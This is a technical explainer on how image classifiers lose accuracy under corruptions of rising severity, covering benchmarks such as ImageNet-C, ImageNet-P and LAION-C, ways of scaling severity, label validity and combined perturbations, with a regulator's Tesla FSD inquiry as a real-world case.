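# How Image Classifiers Fail Under Controlled Perturbations of Increasing Severity

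## What it means to test a classifier with damaged images

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "Persian cat" or "airplane". Its developers usually report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test photographs it labels correctly. But cameras also produce photographs that are out of focus, grainy, foggy or heavily compressed. To test how well a classifier labels such photographs, researchers damage clean test photographs by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the classifier, then count the errors again. The rule is called a corruption, and the different strengths at which researchers apply it are called severity levels.

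*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) begins with a photograph of a Persian cat that the neural network VGG-16 labels correctly. A small amount of Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, changes the label to "toy poodle". Adding random noise instead changes it to "chow-chow". JPEG compression and reduced contrast leave the label correct.

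The cat example raises two questions. The first is how fast the share of correct labels falls as the blur increases. The second is whether two classifiers with the same accuracy fail on the same photographs, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. Suppose two classifiers each label 60 of 100 blurred photographs correctly. They may give the same wrong labels to the same 40 photographs, in which case comparing their answers would never expose a mistake. Or they may fail on entirely different photographs, so that for each photograph, at least one classifier is right.

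### Networks, photographs and boundaries

A developer trains a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the known labels of a large collection of photographs, the training set. The developer then measures its performance on a test set of images not used in training. Much of the research on corruptions uses ImageNet, the photographs used in a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recounts the contest's history. The 2012 edition has 1,000 classes, with 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced VGG-16, mostly used the validation images as its test set, and Dodge and Karam took the images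 they damaged from the same 50,000.

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the most probable class is the true one. Top-5 accuracy requires only that the true class be among the five most probable, because many photographs show several objects while the official label names one. The two measures can differ a great deal on the same images, so comparing a top-5 figure from one study with a top-1 figure from another is not very informative.

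VGG-16 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Each of its units multiplies the values $x$ in a small patch of the picture by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, $\phi(w^T x + b)$. Units at different positions share weights, so a filter that responds to fur in one corner also responds to fur in any other. Later layers combine these responses over larger and larger regions, and a final softmax step turns the last scores into probabilities.

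A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into patches of fixed size and relates every patch to every other through self-attention. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, stress that self-attention captures relations across the whole image, while convolution works on local patches. CLIP, an image-text model, differs in its training. OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder jointly so that a picture and its caption end up close together in a common space. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase for each class and picks the one nearest the photograph in that space.

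Developers also alter training photographs at random, a practice called data augmentation. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes methods ranging from cropping and flipping to Mixup, which interpolates between training examples, and AugMix, which composes varied chains of alterations. Anyone who runs a corruption test needs to know which alterations the network trained on, because a blur test shows how it handles an unfamiliar corruption only if its training images were not blurred.

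A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of VGG-16, consists of 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions by label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Blurring the cat photograph moves it along a path, and somewhere along it the image leaves the region for "Persian cat". Whether a corruption changes the label depends on how far the photograph is from the boundary and whether the corruption moves it towards a near or distant part of the boundary.

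### Three definitions of robustness

In everyday use, "robust" covers several properties that need separate tests. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes three. Here $f$ is the classifier, and $(x, y)$ is a photograph and its true label, drawn from a distribution $D$ of ordinary images. Clean accuracy is the probability that the classifier labels the photograph correctly, $P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x)=y)$.

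Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

To test a classifier with damaged images, researchers apply a corruption $c$ to the photographs and count how many the classifier labels correctly. They repeat this for other corruptions and average the results, ideally weighting each corruption by how often it occurs in the world.

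Perturbation robustness is the stability of the prediction under small changes, such as a shift by one pixel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\right]$$

The true label $y$ has dropped out of the condition. All that counts is whether the classifier gives the altered photograph the same label as the original. (Hendrycks and Dietterich reserve "perturbation" for small changes of this sort. In wider use the word covers any alteration of an image, corruptions included.)

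Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change that someone could tailor to this particular classifier:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern of pixel changes, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size, and $b$ is a small limit on that size. As written, the formula applies the same $\delta$ to every photograph, chosen to do the most harm overall. Attackers usually search for a new $\delta$ for each photograph, and the quantity of interest is then the share of photographs that no permitted $\delta$ can cause the classifier to mislabel. A corruption test moves each photograph relative to the decision boundary in a few directions fixed in advance, sometimes a long way, while an adversarial test moves it only a short way but tries to find the worst direction.

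A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. An extreme case is a program that answers "bottle" for every image. Its perturbation robustness is a perfect 1 because its answer never changes, but its corruption robustness on ImageNet's 1,000 equally frequent classes is 0.001.

Real networks show the same split in a milder form. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared the network VGG-19 with a version that includes batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals between layers. The normalized version had lower clean error (25.8% against 27.6%) and lower mean corruption error (81.6 against 88.9). Mean corruption error divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of the older network AlexNet. But the normalized version's predictions were less stable under tiny changes, and someone who ran only the corruption test would still have picked it. Hendrycks and Dietterich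 do not consider this a fundamental trade-off, with good reason, since moving from the network ResNet-50 to the larger ResNeXt-101 improved both corruption error and stability.

Adversarial results are even harder to predict from the other two. Gupta and Passerone tested ConvNeXt-L, a modern CNN, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet where it labelled every clean photograph correctly. An attack that computes its change in one step reduced accuracy to 89.4%, while an attack with the same budget that refines the change over many steps reduced it to 8.4%. A defence that fails against attacks can still help with other changes. Attackers had already broken adversarial logit pairing when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on small everyday changes, where it reduced by 41% how often a network's label flipped. Training against attacks can also do harm elsewhere. Gupta and Passerone cite evidence that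 it lowers accuracy on some natural shifts, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) gives this as its reason for also running corruption tests on models without such training.

### From the blur studies to a common benchmark

Dodge and Karam describe their 2016 study as the first large evaluation of deep networks on natural images under several kinds and levels of damage. They tested four CNNs on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each class, under blur, noise, reduced contrast and two forms of compression. All four networks lost accuracy quickly under blur and noise. Compression hardly mattered until the JPEG quality setting, which runs to 100, fell below 10. Dodge and Karam judged that a person could still easily recognise the images at a noise level where the networks' average accuracy had dropped below 20%.

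That observation leaves open whether the networks were at fault or the blur had removed too much detail for the object to be identified. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They first measured VGG-16 under simulated defocus, in which the blur is a disk of growing radius. Top-5 accuracy fell from 90.9% on sharp images to 88.1%, 81.5%, 72.7% and 61.0% at radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels. Each increase in radius lowered accuracy by more than the one before, from 2.8 points at first to 11.7 at the end. They then briefly continued training the network on a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs. Accuracy at radius 8 rose to 87.0%, and accuracy on sharp images barely changed. The blurred images therefore still contained most of the information needed, but the original network had not learned to use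 it.

But the same extra training on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur, from 83.3% to 80.7%. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested whether training on one distortion helps with others, using twelve kinds of distortion and 16 broad categories, where guessing yields 6.25% accuracy. Networks trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, stayed close to guessing on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and the reverse was also true. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises reached only 11 to 14% on the noise left out, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

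Geirhos and colleagues also looked at which wrong labels the networks gave. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every photograph "bottle", whatever it showed. Under phase noise, a different distortion, its most common labels were "dog" and "bird". An accuracy curve would show both as a fall towards chance, but not the pattern in the errors.

By then the general finding was established, but the results were not comparable across studies. Vasiljevic and colleagues reported top-5 accuracy over 1,000 classes, while Geirhos and colleagues reported accuracy over 16, and each team used its own distortions and severity levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed test to stop researchers from changing the criteria or picking favourable results. Their ImageNet-C, now a standard benchmark, applies 15 corruptions at five severity levels to the ImageNet validation images, and they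 asked researchers not to train on those corruptions.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary image editing, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the models' internal representations of images were generally not robust. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from severity level 3. Shot noise, the graininess caused by light arriving as discrete photons, did so from level 4.

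### Ordinary damage in use

Dodge and Karam argued for average-case tests because carefully chosen worst-case noise is unlikely to occur in practice, whereas faults in capture, transmission and storage occur constantly. This argument is weaker when someone could gain by fooling the system, as at a border checkpoint. Such systems also need adversarial tests.

An average over corruptions also depends on which ones it includes and how it weights them. According to *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP correctly labels 25.7% of ImageNet-C images on average, but 55.0% of those with changed brightness and 13.0% of those with Gaussian noise, which appears in low light. The benchmark weights all 15 corruptions equally, although the definition of corruption robustness weights each by how often it really occurs. For a camera used at night, the 13.0% is probably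 a better guide than the average.

Crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) illustrate what such damage can do. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to stay attentive. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, dust or similar conditions may have impaired the cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect these common conditions, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some crashes, it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to the Reuters story in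 Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

FSD is a whole driving system, and its crashes have several possible causes, including driver inattention, so the case does not measure any classifier's accuracy. But it is relevant to a suggestion that Vasiljevic and colleagues made after their blur experiments. VGG-16 spread its probabilities over many more classes when the photograph was blurred, and they suggested that a system could use this low confidence as a signal, for instance to request another picture. A car moving at speed has little time to take one, and NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to recognise degraded vision and warn the driver appropriately.

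The regulator has since asked for something close to a corruption test. In a letter of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla to state the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must give the physical conditions behind each figure, such as visibility range or fog density. Fog on a road can be described in metres of visibility, but the designer of a test chooses the severity scale for fog added to a stored photograph.

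## Choosing the perturbations and setting their severity

The designer of a corruption test must choose which corruptions to include and how severe to make each level. Both choices can change how robust a network appears. A network may look robust because its training included most of the test's corruptions, or fragile because the highest severity leaves little in the image to recognise.

### The fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C

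Many tests start from ImageNet-C or reuse its code. Hendrycks and Dietterich sorted its 15 corruptions into four groups and added one extra corruption to each group.

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
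| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | saturation |

Most of these imitate a fault with a known cause. Impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels extreme values, can come from bit errors. Zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly towards an object, and frost appears when ice crystals coat the lens. With five severity levels per corruption, each of the 50,000 validation images yields 75 damaged versions, for a total of 3.75 million. Real damage varies even at a fixed severity, so each image gets its own fog cloud, and other corruptions also vary between images where possible.

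The benchmark tests how a network copes with unfamiliar damage, so researchers should not train on its 15 corruptions, and if they do, they should say so. They may train on other images, crop and mirror them, and add distortions that are not in the test, such as uniform noise. Four extra corruption types let researchers check a method while they are still adjusting it, without fitting it to the test. However, these types resemble the test corruptions. Gaussian blur, for example, looks much like defocus blur, so a method adjusted on one will probably improve on the other. Some later studies, including *SwordBench*, use all 19 types, which leaves none held out.

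The downloadable images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. A researcher who instead generates the noise from the published code and feeds the resulting images directly to the network is using slightly different pictures, and should report which version produced the results.

### Small changes, frame by frame

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure perturbation robustness, the stability of a prediction under tiny changes. They turned each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of perturbation: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. In the two noise sequences, every frame is the clean photograph with new, faint noise added. In the other eight, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one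 before it. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture moves sideways one pixel at a time.

The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the predicted label changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x_j^{(i)}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$,

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right]$$

Noise frames have no order in time, so each is compared with the clean first frame. ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on the scale sequences. Over 30 steps, its label changes between four and five times on average, although the sequence shows one object slowly changing size.

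Each flip shows that the image crossed a decision boundary from one frame to the next. A flip can correct a mistake as well as cause one, so it does not show whether the new label is right. ImageNet-P therefore complements a test of accuracy at increasing severity but cannot replace it.

### Corruptions that follow the depth of the scene

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat sheet. Its motion blur smears a nearby fence and a distant hill by the same amount, and its fog is a random cloud texture that takes no account of distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or three-dimensional shape of the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical model:

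$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the clean colour at pixel $x$, $A$ is the light that the fog itself sends to the camera, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. At $\beta=0.03$ per metre, about 55% of the light from an object 20 metres away reaches the camera, but only 5% from one at 100 metres. The distance at which 5% of the light gets through is about $3/\beta$, so a designer can set the severity in metres. This distance is close to the kind of figure the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla to supply.

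Kar and colleagues simulate defocus by dividing the scene into depth layers, keeping one layer sharp and blurring the others according to their distance from it. They simulate camera motion by converting the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moving a virtual camera through it and merging the views, so near objects smear more than distant ones.

ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements, but a network called MiDaS can estimate depth from the picture. The resulting corruptions look physically plausible, although an error in the depth estimate will put blur or fog in the wrong place. The main experiments test networks that estimate depth or surface orientation, so the results are better evidence that the corruptions are realistic than of how much accuracy an image classifier would lose.

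A flat list of corruptions leaves out the cause of the damage as well as depth. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, classify each type of damage by how it looks and by where it arises: in the environment, in the sensor and lens, in the image-processing software, or in transmission and the wider system. Defocus, camera motion and over-smoothing by software all look like blur, but they differ in spatial pattern and in what makes them worse. A designer with a particular camera in mind can go through these four stages to check whether the test has left one out. ImageNet-C, for example, has little from the last stage, such as the sudden faults of a failing circuit board.

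### When the damage is no longer new

Researchers who train on ImageNet can follow the rule against training on the test corruptions, but nobody can follow it with hundreds of millions of images scraped from the web, because many of them are already blurred, noisy or compressed. Data augmentation that resembles the test corruptions causes a similar problem. In either case, a good score on ImageNet-C may reflect an ability to handle unfamiliar corruptions or just exposure to similar ones during training.

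Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) responded with *LAION-C*, a benchmark named after LAION, a family of large web-scraped image collections. It uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. The researchers grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "bird" and "boat", and chose 273 validation images for each broad class. Applying each distortion at five severity levels produced 131,040 test images, on which they compared 58 vision models.

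The LAION-C paper offers evidence that its images are more novel than those of ImageNet-C. A search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms easily found pictures with similar damage. This shows that such pictures are present, but not how common they are. The 58 models' scores had also levelled off near the top on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but varied widely on LAION-C. However, a low score can also mean that a distortion has wiped out the object.

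The remaining evidence is a distance between collections of images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) passes every image through a network, summarises the resulting features by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and compares two collections:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Measured with features from a CLIP-trained vision transformer, LAION-C's distance from LAION was about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The larger distance supports the claim that LAION-C is novel, although images of pure static would also be far from LAION.

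To rule out that explanation, Li and colleagues had to show that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object. They took a very large vision transformer, already trained on two billion LAION images and on ImageNet, and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the LAION-C distortions added. Its accuracy, in percent, rose on all six:

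| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical strokes redraw it in its own colours | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Segments and colour channels shift out of place | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares of a grid turn alternately lighter and darker | 88.2 | 97.8 |
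| Geometric shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover parts of it | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of it | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Accuracy on undistorted images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. As in the blur experiment of Vasiljevic and colleagues, if training on distorted images restores accuracy, the images still contained the information needed to classify them. Errors that remain after retraining don't prove that the information was lost. The retrained network still misclassified a third of the Stickers images, perhaps because the patches hid the objects or perhaps because the network had learned too little. And since it probably relied on clues that people would not use, its correct answers don't prove that a person could name the objects.

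Choosing novel perturbations makes a test less realistic, since no security camera produces a mosaic of other pictures. A manufacturer who wants to know how a product will behave in fog should test it in realistic fog, even if the network saw many foggy pictures in training. LAION-C is suited to testing whether a network can handle damage that nobody anticipated. It also separates similar models better. Across nine models pre-trained on LAION, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common tests of this type.

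### Why "level 3" is not one quantity

A severity level only ranks the strengths of one corruption, so level 3 of fog need not match level 3 of blur. To measure how much each level damages an image, Becker and colleagues applied 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C to photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and compared each result with the original.

They used three measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixel values. On the usual scale from 0 to 255,

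$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

It is measured in decibels (dB), and a lower value means more damage. A drop of 10 dB means a tenfold increase in squared error.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the shared pattern $\sigma_{xy}$ of matching regions $x$ and $y$ in the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

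The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by values near zero. Identical regions have an SSIM of 1, so $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ rises with damage. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a trained network and adds up the weighted differences between its internal responses. Despite the name, a higher LPIPS means the images are less alike.

At level 3, six of the corruptions came out as follows:

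| Corruption, level 3 | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 26.7 | 0.012 | 0.286 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.017 | 0.428 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.027 | 0.513 |
| Contrast | 14.4 | 0.148 | 0.339 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.311 |
| Frost | 9.7 | 0.297 | 0.394 |

The levels are unequal, and the size of the difference depends on the measure. JPEG and fog differ by 14.4 dB, a roughly 28-fold difference in squared error, but they are nearly equal by LPIPS. Gaussian noise does the most damage of the six by LPIPS.

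Some severity scales don't rise steadily. Elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions, changes the image more at level 2 than at level 5 by all three measures (PSNR is 12.8 dB at level 2 and 18.2 dB at level 5). If a classifier's accuracy on this corruption rises between levels 2 and 3, the scale is a more likely explanation than the classifier.

Severity levels also differ between software packages. Becker and colleagues compared the Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C with the Gaussian blur in a toolkit for image-quality research. The two use different settings at each level, so "Gaussian blur, level 3" specifies the amount of blur only if the software is also named.

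Their benchmark tests object detection, which requires a network to draw a box around each object as well as name it. How much performance the detectors lost is therefore not an estimate of how much a classifier would lose. The measured distances don't depend on the task, but they may depend on the size of the photographs, since a blur a few pixels wide removes more detail from a small picture than from a large one. Anyone working with ImageNet should measure the distances again.

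### Spacing the levels

A designer can space the levels by the raw parameter of the corruption, by the measured distance between images, or by the accuracy that results. Impulse noise makes a simple example because its parameter is just the share of pixels replaced. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, follows the ImageNet-C design and lists the shares for its five levels as 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17 and 0.27. These look uneven. But the squared error of an image grows in proportion to the share of pixels replaced, so equal steps in PSNR require equal ratios between shares:

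| Spacing rule | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values in use | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Equal steps in share of pixels | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Equal steps in PSNR | 0.03 | 0.052 | 0.09 | 0.156 | 0.27 |

The values in use are close to evenly spaced in PSNR. Consistent with this, Becker and colleagues measured steps of 3.0, 1.8, 2.8 and 2.0 dB for impulse noise.

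The spacing rule also determines the shape of the degradation curve, the plot of accuracy against severity. Suppose a classifier loses 10 percentage points with every equal step in PSNR. Its curve is a straight line on the scale in the bottom row, but on the scale with equal steps in the share of pixels, it loses 20 points between levels 1 and 2, then about 9, 6 and 5. Someone who saw only the second plot might think the classifier is especially sensitive to faint noise.

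Designers can also use measured distance to match the severity of different corruptions. Kar and colleagues set the strength of each depth-aware corruption so that its average SSIM at each level matched that of its 2D counterpart in ImageNet-C. Designers can also use people's ratings of image quality. *DistortBench* (2026), a test of whether models can identify distortions, takes most of its severity levels from an image collection whose makers aimed for even steps in perceived quality. Average ratings in that collection fall from 4.08 at level 1 to 2.01 at level 5, or about half a point per level.

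But perturbations that move the pixels equally far are not equally difficult. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tests a classifier that returns a set of possible labels instead of one, with a threshold chosen on clean images so that the set should usually include the true label. On ImageNet-C at level 5, the set contained the true label for 74.6% of images with changed brightness, 22.9% of those with defocus blur and 5.3% of those with changed contrast. Brightness was much easier than contrast even though, when measured on the COCO photographs, it moves the pixels further at level 5 (PSNR 9.4 dB against 12.9 dB). The order of difficulty can also change with severity. At level 3, contrast was easier than defocus blur (60.0% against 50.0%).

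*A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) compared four automatic image quality scores with the accuracy of three networks across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity level in ImageNet-C. The rank correlations were between 0.01 and 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For single images, the scores were little better than chance at predicting whether the network would be right. Drenkow and Unberath suggest that the scores and the networks respond to different features of the image. These scores are computed without the original image, so the result doesn't apply directly to PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

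The remaining approach sets the levels by how difficult the images are to classify. Li and colleagues tuned each distortion in LAION-C so that accuracy started near perfect and fell until, at the highest level, either people or a vision transformer called ViT-B did no better than chance. This avoids a test in which every network scores 95% at every level, or one in which all of them fail from level 2 on. However, the scale then depends on the people or model used to calibrate it. If ViT-B is also one of the classifiers being compared, the test puts it at a disadvantage, and perhaps other networks with the same weaknesses too. A designer can avoid this by calibrating on a model outside the comparison and then keeping the levels fixed.

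How much the spacing of severity levels matters depends on the claim. If two classifiers receive the same damaged images, a claim that one got more of them right at level 3 holds however the levels are spaced. Claims that accuracy falls faster at low severity, or that a network handles fog better than noise, depend on the scale. A report that makes such claims should give the raw parameters and preferably a measured distance for each level.

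### When the perturbation destroys the label

A corruption test compares a classifier's prediction on a corrupted image with the label of the clean image, which is fair only if the corrupted image still shows the labelled object. Heavy corruption can erase the object. Other changes can turn it into something else without erasing anything, as when rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9.

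At CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a way to estimate this risk. They call a change safe if it preserves the true label and unsafe if it does not. The size of the change in pixels is a poor guide, so they also take its direction into account. For a photograph $x$ and a change $\delta$, they compute

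$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Each $u$ is the direction from $x$ to a training image of a different class, with 50 representative images for each class. The product $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far the change moves the photograph in that direction, and $g$ is half the distance to the other image. A score of 1 therefore means the change moves the photograph halfway towards some image of another class.

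They illustrate it with a photograph of a rose hip and four changes, each with a largest pixel difference of 240 out of 255. Altered saturation scores 0.38, Gaussian noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30. The fourth change, which turns the photograph into a picture of another class, scores 3.16. The order is sensible, but the cut-off of 1 that they use elsewhere would reject the motion-blurred picture, which still shows a rose hip.

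Muthukumar and colleagues then applied 30 types of corruption at five levels to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Noise and blur generally scored low even at level 5, and a person looking at the pictures could still make out the content. Weather and digital corruptions scored high at level 5, where they tend to remove most of the useful signal. These scores are a good reason to inspect those groups, but not to discard them. The digital group includes brightness, and at level 5 brightness the label sets in *Predicted Class Correction* still contained the true label for about three quarters of the photographs. A uniformly brighter picture may score high just because it moves towards other bright pictures.

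*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), on networks that adjust themselves while in use, tests only at level 5, the highest, as earlier work in that field did. The true label is in 74.6% of the sets for brightness and 5.3% for contrast, so no single rule about keeping or dropping level 5 will suit every corruption. It is better to check each corruption separately, by further training, as in LAION-C, or by showing the pictures to people, and to report level 5 on its own.

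The check matters even more when comparing which images two classifiers get wrong. If 20 of 100 damaged photographs show nothing recognisable, both classifiers will fail on nearly all of those 20, so they will appear to share a weakness even though the test caused the errors.

### Several perturbations at once

A photo taken on a wet night may have blur, noise and low contrast all at once, but ImageNet-C applies its corruptions one at a time (apart from the light JPEG compression). Combinations are hard to test because there are so many. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) count the combinations of three perturbations, each either absent or at one of five levels. There are $6^3=216$: one with no perturbation, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. If the order of application matters, the total is $1+15+2\cdot75+6\cdot125=916$.

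Order often matters, because blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise away, while adding noise to a blurred picture leaves the noise sharp. But most of the 916 sequences don't correspond to anything a camera does. Light passes through fog before it reaches the lens and then the sensor, and the image is compressed afterwards. A designer who follows the stages listed by Becker and colleagues can often use a single order, which brings the number back to about 216.

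If the perturbations acted independently, multiplying a classifier's accuracies under each one would predict its accuracy under any combination, so the combinations would not need testing. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.9 under the first perturbation alone, 0.8 under the second and 0.7 under the third. Arif and colleagues would then expect $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ for the first two together and 0.504 for all three. They compare such predictions with measured results using a chi-squared test, which checks whether the differences are larger than expected by chance. If 650 of 1,000 images were classified correctly where the rule predicts 720, the difference would be almost five standard errors, large enough to reject independence.

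However, the multiplication rule counts errors on clean images more than once. One of the networks in the study labels 94.7% of clean images correctly. Two perturbations with no effect would each leave it at 94.7%, but the rule would give $0.947^2$, or 89.7%, for the pair. On 10,000 images, the test would reject independence even though neither perturbation had any effect. Dividing the product by the clean accuracy removes this error. A deeper problem is that the same photographs may be vulnerable to both kinds of damage. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean photographs correctly, then gets 20 wrong under blur alone and 20 wrong under noise alone. If the failures are independent, it will get 64 right when both are applied. If the same 20 fail each time, it can get up to 80 right.

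Arif and colleagues therefore avoid assuming independence. They run every test with one or two perturbations and use the results to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the results of tests with three or four. On four image tasks and one language task, the error averaged over regions of the test space was under 7%, with 60 to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. The largest error in the hardest region, where all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, was 10.9 percentage points. The forest had no training data from that region. The predictions are accurate enough to find combinations worth a closer look, but not to distinguish two classifiers a few points apart.

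Combining perturbations also makes it harder to tell whether an image's label is still valid. Arif and colleagues estimate this with the kernel inception distance, a statistical distance from undamaged images. They compare two combinations applied to one photograph, each with levels that add up to 10. Four perturbations at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5 gave a distance of 0.043 and a picture that was probably still valid, while three perturbations gave 0.088 and a picture that probably was not. The sum of the levels is therefore no guide to validity. The distance is an imperfect guide, because they also found pictures with equal distances, only one of which was identifiable. They leave the cut-off to people who know the conditions in which the system will work.

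## Measuring how fast accuracy falls

Testing one classifier on ImageNet-C produces 76 error rates, 75 for the damaged images and one for the clean photographs. They are easiest to understand when plotted as accuracy against severity, with a separate line for each corruption and the clean photographs at severity 0. Each line, called a degradation curve, shows the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs, how steeply it falls and whether the fall levels off.

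Fifteen curves per classifier are still too many for a ranking, so most papers reduce them to a single score. The usual scores come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and each measures something different.

### The standard scores

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity level $s$. The corruption error (CE) adds up these errors over the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

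$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

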